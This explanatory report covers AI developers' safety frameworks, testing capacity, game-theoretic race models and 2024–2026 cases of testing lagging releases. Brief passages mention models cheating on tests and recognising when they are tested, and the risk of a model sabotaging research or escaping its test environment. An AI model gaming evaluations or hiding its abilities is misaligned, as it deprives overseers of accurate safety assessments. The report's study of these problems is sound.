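# AI developers' safety commitments under competitive pressure and limited testing capacity

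## What is a safety commitment, and what is testing capacity?

A safety commitment is an AI developer's stated promise to test, protect, delay or withhold a model under given conditions. The promises that attract the most attention come from frontier developers, companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A frontier developer usually collects its commitments in a published document called a safety framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks deal mainly with severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or carries out damaging cyberattacks.

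Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which stronger protections should apply. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. The two main types of protection are security measures and deployment measures. Security measures keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of the model, through trained refusals, output filters or customer checks. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds as points that also call for deeper inspection. A more capable model therefore tends to need more testing as well as more protection.

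The practice dates from 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of March 2025, and its December update lists the same twelve. State laws came next, including California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

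The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in 2024, are still the closest thing to a common text (archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Signatories undertake to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. If they cannot, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text contains no exception based on what rivals do. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and may change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly. Companies must assign "sufficient resources" to keeping the commitments, but the text gives no figure for staff, computing power or time. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the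 twenty signatories as having published no framework, and two more, IBM and Samsung, as having published documents of a different kind.

### From training to a release decision

Suppose a developer starts to train a model called Heron. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, illustrates when staff should test it. From the start of training, they run quick, possibly automated tests each time Heron's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles. They run them again after each later phase of training, before more teams get access, and before Heron gets new tools.

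The template has an unusually concrete threshold for cyberattack. A model crosses it when it can solve half of the offensive hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Quick tests suggest that Heron might be close, so the developer starts the full assessment, which the template requires before release in any case. Evaluation staff connect a version of Heron without its trained refusals to hacking tools. In the first week, it solves 35% of the eight-hour problems. Then an engineer notices that a bug in the test software has been ending many runs early. After staff fix the bug and improve the instructions, Heron solves 55% in the third week. If the developer had stopped after the first week, it would have recorded the same model as below the threshold. The numbers here are invented, but this problem occurs in real assessments.

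Heron exceeds the capability threshold, so it needs protections to match. Under the template, the developer should have had strong security against theft in place before building such a model, and customers must prove who they are before they can use its advanced hacking abilities. Staff also test the protections, for example by trying to trick Heron into answering requests it should refuse. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the developer releases the model. If it isn't, the developer either adds protections and assesses the model again, which delays the release, or withholds the model. Senior executives usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides, on the advice of an internal safety group.

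Half of the twelve published frameworks cover this whole sequence. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, the step that moved Heron from 35% to 55%.

### Four strengths of commitment

Developers also differ in how firmly they bind themselves. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains commitments at all four levels of firmness worth distinguishing.

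An unconditional commitment holds whatever rivals do, though it can have a trigger, such as a capability threshold. For example, Anthropic promises to keep at least its current protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, classes this as a unilateral commitment. A competitor-contingent commitment depends on what rival developers do. For example, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument for the model's safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

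The other two, public goals and industry-wide recommendations, are weaker. A public goal is a target that a developer announces and reports on without promising to reach it, so the main consequence of missing it is embarrassment. Anthropic puts its planned safety improvements in a roadmap of such goals. An industry-wide recommendation sets out what every frontier developer should do. The company that issues it may campaign for it, as Anthropic intends to, but decline to follow it if other developers don't.

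This ordering does not rank the promises by worth, because even an unconditional promise can be so vague that nobody can tell whether the developer kept it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found this a general weakness. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median of about 18%. With competitor-contingent commitments, the developer must also know what its rivals are doing before it knows what it has promised. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to determine which scenario applies.

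### The parts of testing capacity

All four kinds of promise rely on somebody finding out what the model can do. Testing capacity is the staff, computing power, time, specialist knowledge and outside help that a developer has for judging whether a model is safe. The most detailed official specification is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to meet duties under the EU's AI Act and whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under the Code, evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the particular danger, shown for example by a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. They also need deep access to the model, including a version with few or no protections, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can hunt for bugs of the kind that hid Heron's abilities.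 The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

A rich developer might seem able to buy all of this. Some of it, yes, but not quickly.

Evaluation staff are scarce because the job combines skills that seldom go together. *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a 2026 paper on the supply of evaluators, lists these as expertise in a field, judgement that is hard to write down as rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. It treats the rarity of this combination as a lasting feature of how people become experts, and concludes that extra evaluators without it add little. This applies to writing the hardest tests; running existing ones presumably requires less rare skills. Higher pay does help with recruitment. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter credit the UK's AI Security Institute with hiring leading experts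 through head-hunting, fast recruitment and salaries that were unusually high for government. But they say some of those experts came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so those companies lost some of the expertise the institute gained.

Each danger requires its own specialists, because a virologist can't judge a hacking test and a security researcher can't tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Sometimes the knowledge is also expensive. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a client asked for a harder cyber security test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

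Computing power is the part of testing capacity that money buys most directly. But larger tests need increasing amounts of it, and some are becoming too expensive to build. A developer could also use the chips that run a safety test to train its next model or serve customers instead.

A developer can get more calendar time only by starting earlier or releasing later. Extra chips let tests run in parallel, but a team must still look at one set of results before it can correct the next round of tests. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter cycle had forced teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones and over better methods. Outside testers have far less time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts their usual window at no more than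 a few weeks, and often only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months.

Testing capacity also includes skill at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. A model that fails a task on the first attempt may succeed after further training, with better instructions or with the right software tools, and an attacker would try all of these. OpenAI's framework therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. People learn elicitation largely by practising on earlier models, so a newly hired team starts at a disadvantage. Elicitation is also getting harder. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models have begun to cheat more in tests and to recognise when someone is testing them.

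Outside testers can fill some of these gaps if developers give them access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides what they need into access to the model, information about it, and time. According to Axios, testers often share one connection with a usage cap, which they soon reach. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, together with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits that access with letting its researchers put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR could not have obtained this access without the four companies' consent, even with a bigger budget. A developer willing to give access may also find that no qualified tester is available. In that case, the Code lets the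 developer go ahead without outside testers after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but the developer must count their absence as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Behind in testing, or behind in ability

A testing shortfall is the gap between the testing that a commitment requires and the testing a developer can do in the time it has. Suppose a commitment requires 3,200 hours of expert work and the planned release is 20 business days away. A developer with twenty qualified people, each working eight hours a day, would finish exactly on time. A developer with five would complete only 800 hours, leaving a shortfall of 2,400 hours that would take the same team another 60 business days. Real testing is harder to divide evenly, which if anything leaves the smaller team worse off.

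A capability gap is how far one developer's models are behind another's, often given in months. A developer can lead in capability without leading in testing capacity. The company that trains the best model in the world can have a testing team that is far too small, even when a company half a year behind tests very well.

| | Strong testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading developer** | Can learn early whether a model crosses a threshold. Delay uses up some of its lead. | Reaches new abilities first, with nobody else's results to go by. A firm promise to test holds up its release. |
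| **Trailing developer** | Can keep a promise to test on time. Any further delay leaves it further behind. | Can lean on what others have learned about stronger models. Once it catches up, it must wait, find help or release with too little testing. |

Placing real companies in the table takes some guesswork. Anthropic belongs towards the top left, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) commends its strong elicitation in tests of its frontier models. For the bottom right, the frameworks of two smaller developers respond in opposite ways to the same difficulty. Magic, which builds coding models, promises to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous abilities are ready. According to METR, G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, presumes its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on the relevant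 public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluation has definitively placed below that threshold.

Borrowing of this kind takes little effort and is fairly sensible for a weaker model. It stops working as the capability gap closes, and a leader cannot do it at all. The Seoul text has a similar effect, because AGORA's copy defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. If the text is read literally, a developer that is well behind has few duties until it catches up, and then it needs a testing team that it may never have built.

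A developer short of testing capacity might accept the same safety commitments as everyone else, or hold out for later or weaker ones. If frontier developers bargain over common rules, a testing shortfall could weaken a company's bargaining position, or strengthen it by making its refusal more believable. Whatever they agree, somebody has to be able to check that each developer did the testing it promised, and to make breaking the promise worse for the developer than keeping it.

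## Why does competition push safety standards down?

Keeping a safety commitment takes staff time and computing power and delays a release by weeks, while most of the harm it prevents would fall on people outside the company. A rival that skips the same work can release first. Researchers have built mathematical models of this problem since at least 2013, and in 2026 they reported experiments in which people, and then language models, played the developers in one of these mathematical models. In most of the mathematical models, close competition can lower safety. The size of the effect depends on what the winner gets, who suffers from a disaster, and whether precautions slow a developer down.

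### One race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and only its AI matters. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team equally.

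A team whose own AI works gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would lose its market to the winner has high enmity even if it doesn't hate its rival.

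The score subtracts safety from capability, so both are measured on the same scale. If total safety would delay a team by ten months, a capability gap of 0.2 equals a two-month lead.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can still overtake, but only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so overtaking earns it at most about *s* − Δ. Staying behind earns it (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore stays behind as long as

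(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing the race. That level is Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, its safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but its payoff would be about 0.2, and it already gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind. At enmity 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Measured in months, a two-month lead supports four months of precautions at enmity 0.5. At enmity 1, the maximum, it supports only two months, the length of the lead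 itself. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model only while it believes it has a significant lead follows roughly this logic.

When capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the second-best team tends to be closer to the leader. With capabilities spread between 0 and 1 and enmity at 1, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. The risk falls if teams differ widely in skill, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

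The most surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three situations: no team knows anyone's capability (even its own), each team knows only its own, or every team knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
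| **Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in. In the first row, the average odds favour total safety, so information can only reduce safety. Once teams can see each other, the leader finds out when the race is close, which is when it has to cut safety most. A leader that finds it is far ahead can take more precautions, but safety cannot rise above 1, so learning of a large lead raises safety less than learning of a close race lowers it.

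In the middle case, each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take safety risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if its rival is close behind. The second row is an exception that the paper acknowledges: with low enmity and small differences in capability, full information can be safer than private information.

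This result seems to count against having developers publish what their models can do, but the teams in this model choose their level of safety once and can't react afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, and it reaches the opposite conclusion. A firm that can hide its internal capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Frontier developers do watch and respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide on this point.

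### A race with many rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divide the race into rounds. In each round a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them, and can sell intermediate products along the way. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the payoffs. Two developers split a market in proportion to their speed, and a developer that follows the precautions also pays for them.

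Suppose two developers split a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. Safety costs a developer 1 per round, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. If both are safe, each gets 2 and pays 1, leaving 1. If both are unsafe, each keeps 2. If only one is safe, the unsafe one gets 1.5/2.5 of the market, which is 2.4, and the safe one gets 1.6 and pays 1, leaving 0.6.

| A developer's payoff in one round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
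|---|---|---|
| **It plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **It plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe play earns a developer 1.4 more than safe play, whatever its rival does. The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each follow their own interest both end up worse off, except that here two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, earning 2 each instead of 1. Within a single round, a developer has no reason to play safe.

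Competition pushes safety standards down because of the payoffs at the end of the race. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that has played unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The more often it played unsafe, the more likely the setback is. The probability of a setback for a developer that always plays unsafe is *p*.

Han and colleagues derive two thresholds for *p* in short races, where the prize is much larger than the income from each round. Two unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so both would be better off playing safe if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* above 0.33. But if only one developer plays unsafe, it takes the whole prize instead of half. Against a rival who is equally likely to play either way, unsafe play is therefore the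 better choice until *p* reaches 0.78.

When the risk of a setback is between 0.33 and 0.78, the developers face a dilemma. Both would gain if both played safe, but developers who copy whatever earns most end up playing unsafe. Above 0.78, the fear of a setback is enough to keep them safe. Below 0.33, they do better if both play unsafe, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation there would reduce welfare. However, they measure welfare as the developers' own average payoff. If the public bears some of the damage, precautions become worthwhile at a risk lower than 0.33.

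The length of the race also matters. In very long races, the prize adds little to each round's income, and safe strategies came to dominate in simulations with a setback risk of 0.6. The game does not include agreements between developers, though later versions add punishments for unsafe play.

### People and language models in the same game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play this game online. Each participant ran a company and faced one competitor. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, with the round payoffs in the table above. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

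Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which cost all of that player's earnings from the race. The risk for someone who always played unsafe was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For players who never change their strategy, the expected earnings in units work out as follows:

| Maximum setback risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
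|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the later risk is 10%, unsafe play is the better choice against either kind of opponent. At 60%, a player facing a safe opponent earns more by playing safe (59 against 49), while a player facing an unsafe one earns more by playing unsafe (27 against 5). Safe play is then the better choice only for a player who can trust the opponent to play safe too. Even at 90%, a player who expects an unsafe opponent does slightly better by also playing unsafe.

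Small amounts of cheating are harder to deter. If one player always plays safe and the other plays unsafe only in the first of nine rounds, the second player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that one unsafe round carries a setback risk of only 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99 units instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that always playing safe is never a stable strategy when opponents can play this way. At 90%, the stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move.

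The researchers recruited 471 people. Of these, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. From the second round on, participants chose the safe option 42% of the time. The rate was 36% in the group facing a 10% risk, which the researchers added later, and 44% in each of the groups facing 60% and 90% risks. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, people facing a 90% risk were no safer than those facing 60%, and a separate gambling task did not predict who would choose the unsafe option.

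The odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high when the opponent's last move had been unsafe. This comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers designed after seeing their original predictions fail, and it shows an association without proving a cause. The pattern fits what people know about repeated games, where many players treat their opponents as their opponents treat them.

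The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe play. But this effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without each player's first-round choice in the analysis. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

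A bigger limitation is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment has no group of solo developers for comparison. Unsafe choices also brought higher rewards in every round, so someone working alone for the same rewards might have taken the same risks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to a rival's behaviour than of whether having a rival makes them less safe.

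*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models on the two-player game. Each model played against itself, and the study compared the resulting 60 player records per model with 340 human records. Over the first five rounds, people chose the safe option 44% of the time. The models ranged from 83% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 17% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 78% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 46%, was closest to the human average.

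Most of the difference between people and models doesn't show up in averages. Pham and colleagues used software to group records with similar moves and found eleven patterns. People's records covered all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Some models also reacted far more sharply to risk than people did. Gemini-3-Flash never played safe at a maximum risk of 10% but did so 46% of the time at 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at low risk and almost never at high risk.

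In a separate set of races, changing the description of the company's executive in the models' instructions from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but was right only 22% of the time when it had to update the state of the race after a move, and 17% when it had to calculate an expected payoff. A model that often chose the safe option may therefore have been reacting to the word "safe" more than weighing the prize against the risk. The results are useful for understanding language models as experimental subjects but provide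 very little evidence about AI companies.

### Testing the assumptions

Both games assume that precautions slow development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states this condition explicitly: rivals reduce alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, to a bare minimum *if* that work slows the growth of capability. Without the speed advantage, unsafe play in the round game no longer wins the prize, which matters most. It also earns less per round, because its extra payoff falls from 1.4 to 1, the amount that safe players give up by taking precautions.

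*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The assumption that speed and safety compete for the same resources seems broadly right for testing before release, because tests take calendar time and chips. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they would expect to lose from reaching AGI.

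Some kinds of safety work help sell the product. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, a commenter suggested to Armstrong that teams would need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. That is surely true of an AI agent that might delete a customer's files. It is less true of the severe dangers that safety frameworks cover. A law firm, for example, gains little from a chatbot that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.

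Neither game includes customers who pay for reliability. In the round game, a safe developer would need an extra 1.4 per round from such customers to match an unsafe one, which is more than a third of the entire market. Even then, it would lose the final prize to a faster rival. Customer demand could therefore remove the temptation to develop unsafely in ordinary business but leave it in place for a breakthrough that everyone expects to be decisive.

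A race is much fiercer when there is only one winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of competing countries, lets the winner's advantage vary, so that the loser of a race that ends safely may still do well. A smaller advantage has the same effect as lower enmity in Armstrong's model. Bova and colleagues examine one way to reduce the advantage, a "windfall clause" under which the winner gives away part of its profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and firms value those donations at 60% of what they would value the money for themselves. Starting from enmity 1, effective enmity falls to 0.625, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 can maintain safety of 0.32 instead of 0.2, which still leaves a 68% chance of disaster.

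Today's frontier developers sell competing models side by side, which looks more like a shared market than a single prize, but firms that share a market can still race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits continuously, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster ends the profits of both. The firms race if the risk of disaster is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

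Liability has no role in Armstrong's model, because a disaster already reduces every team to zero. In the round game, an unsafe player that has a setback loses its own earnings but doesn't pay for harm to anyone else. A law that made developers pay for such harm would make unsafe play more expensive for them, much like a higher setback risk. The human experiment gives a rough idea of how people might respond. Safe choices were about 8 percentage points more common when the maximum risk was 60% than when it was 10%, with no further increase at 90%. Companies with lawyers and insurers might respond more strongly than people playing for £2. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability works least well for the largest disasters.

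Armstrong's model also assumes that teams can choose any level of safety and know exactly what level they have chosen, an assumption that matters a great deal for testing capacity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race in which both players learn about safety at the same rate and can't change that rate. Real developers differ in how well they can measure safety. A developer with a testing shortfall might aim for a safety level of 0.4 and have no way to tell whether it has reached it.

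### The race to the top

The best-known reply to this argument comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but argues that a responsible company can counteract it by setting off a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

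Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt, and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry.

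Armstrong's model can accommodate this argument with a small change. Suppose that a good reputation, through better recruits or more loyal customers, restores half of the speed each team loses by taking precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can then double its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. If reputation restored all of the lost speed, precautions would no longer slow anyone down and the race to the bottom would disappear. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the lost speed reputation restores, which nobody seems to have measured.

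Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He doesn't say how many practices spread this way, and his account of recruitment doesn't name any. Other companies did adopt safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, which offers some outside support. But imitation is only one possible cause, since many of these companies had promised a framework at the Seoul summit and some may have expected regulation.

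The copying also seems to have been shallow, since most frameworks received low grades. This is roughly what to expect if a company's reputation depends on what outsiders can see. A job candidate can read a company's framework in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to learn whether the company's testers had enough time to catch a bug like the one in the Heron example. The company therefore gains less by giving them that time.

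Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, since a leading company has more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Armstrong's formula implies a second difficulty. A leader gives up some of its lead when it adds extra safety, and a smaller lead makes its example less persuasive.

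## What happens when testing cannot keep up with releases?

A developer that reaches its planned release date with tests unfinished can delay the release, shorten the tests, publish the results later, carry out full assessments less often, or rely on its staff's judgement where it has no good measurement. Developers have done all of these since 2024. Most of the evidence comes from companies' own documents, so the companies that publish most also have the most lapses on record. The best-known case, however, rests on anonymous accounts.

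### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that they previously had months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testing time fell from six months for GPT-4 in 2023 to sometimes less than a week for newer models. All three articles relay the Financial Times report, so they count as one source.

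Eight people agreeing is fairly good evidence that testing time fell. It is weaker evidence that testing got worse, since automated tests can finish in hours what once took people weeks, and six months of testing is not obviously the right standard for every later model. But expert work can only be sped up so much. The commitment in the earlier example required 3,200 hours of expert work, which would take 80 qualified people to finish in a five-day week.

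OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since said on the record, in a Future of Life Institute survey for its Summer 2026 safety index, that the longest continuous access they had each given an outside tester before release was more than two weeks and at most three. Three weeks is 15 business days, while the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 as appropriate for most evaluations. Other testers may have had much less time. Both companies also limited how many queries testers could make. The answers concern later models, so they neither confirm nor refute the 2025 report.

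OpenAI also told the Institute that outside tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Meta said that outside tests of its model Muse Spark finished before broad internal use. The order matters because some dangers can arise before a public release, such as a model sabotaging research or breaking out of its test environment.

### Models before reports

Developers usually publish their test results in a document called a system card or model card. In 2025, some models were released before their cards or without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

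The dates alone don't show whether the testing was also late, since a company may finish its tests on time and be slow to write them up. But on release day, when the public starts to bear any risk, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were finished.

A milder case from 2026 is easier to interpret. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had prepared a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, and would publish it shortly after the launch. It added a link to the report on 10 February. Anthropic's executives could presumably read the report before they approved the release, but nobody outside the company could check its reasoning until the model was in use. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than the release itself, so a very late report can also break the law.

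Developers also save time by relying on earlier assessments. Google refers readers to its Gemini 3 Pro report for details of how it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic had already tested the more powerful Mythos when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes the resulting logic, which was that Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos and so fell on the same side of each threshold. This is reasonable and takes much less work than starting again. But if the first assessment missed something, the mistake carries over to every later assessment based on it.

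### Fewer full assessments

In 2024, Anthropic moved from a full assessment every three months to one every six. This is the clearest documented case of a developer changing a schedule that its testers could not keep to without cutting corners. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also describes the company's first review of its own compliance. Anthropic had completed one set of evaluations three days late. In some others, it had left out standard techniques that might have raised the model's scores slightly, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

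Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It had used the three days to improve the tests, and the model was still well short of the thresholds. The delay seems trivial, but leaving out standard elicitation techniques is more serious because it could change the decision when a model is near a threshold.

The longer interval lets a fixed team test more deeply each time. Testers who have 6,000 hours every six months can spend 3,000 on each of two assessments or all 6,000 on one. But with a single assessment, up to six months of improvements may build up before testing. To limit this, Anthropic kept a second trigger for assessment, a fourfold increase in effective compute.

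The pace of releases has since made the problem harder. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.2 in November, with several other models in between. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a fuller Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. In July 2026, it began allowing Risk Reports to describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make thorough reports easier to produce because they would not have to include very recent changes at short notice.

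### Tests that models have outgrown

The simplest evidence that a model is safe is a low score on a test of something dangerous. Such a test becomes saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the hacking problems in Cybench, a public benchmark, given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its cyber tests could no longer track progress. Opus 4.7 then solved, on the first attempt, 96% of the Cybench problems it was given, and GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's own set of hacking challenges.

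Short test problems are easier than real attacks or research jobs, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. But without a low score as quick proof of safety, the developer needs evidence that takes longer to collect. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models below certain benchmark scores, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

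None of the 16 respondents believed that the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools. Some thought it could with powerful enough supporting software, and an experimental version of that software more than doubled the model's performance in one automated test. The survey is therefore weak support for a major decision. The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, although they knew the job better than any outsider would.

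The reliance on judgement continued. In July, thezvi complained that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated, with no sign of a fix. In November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI progress to run at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI. According to thezvi, METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic to about 1.9 times the rate without it, and possibly up to 3 times.

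The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. METR's estimate was for another internal model of similar ability, and Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Yet a decision this close requires a more precise measurement than anyone seems to have, and more staff would not produce one quickly.

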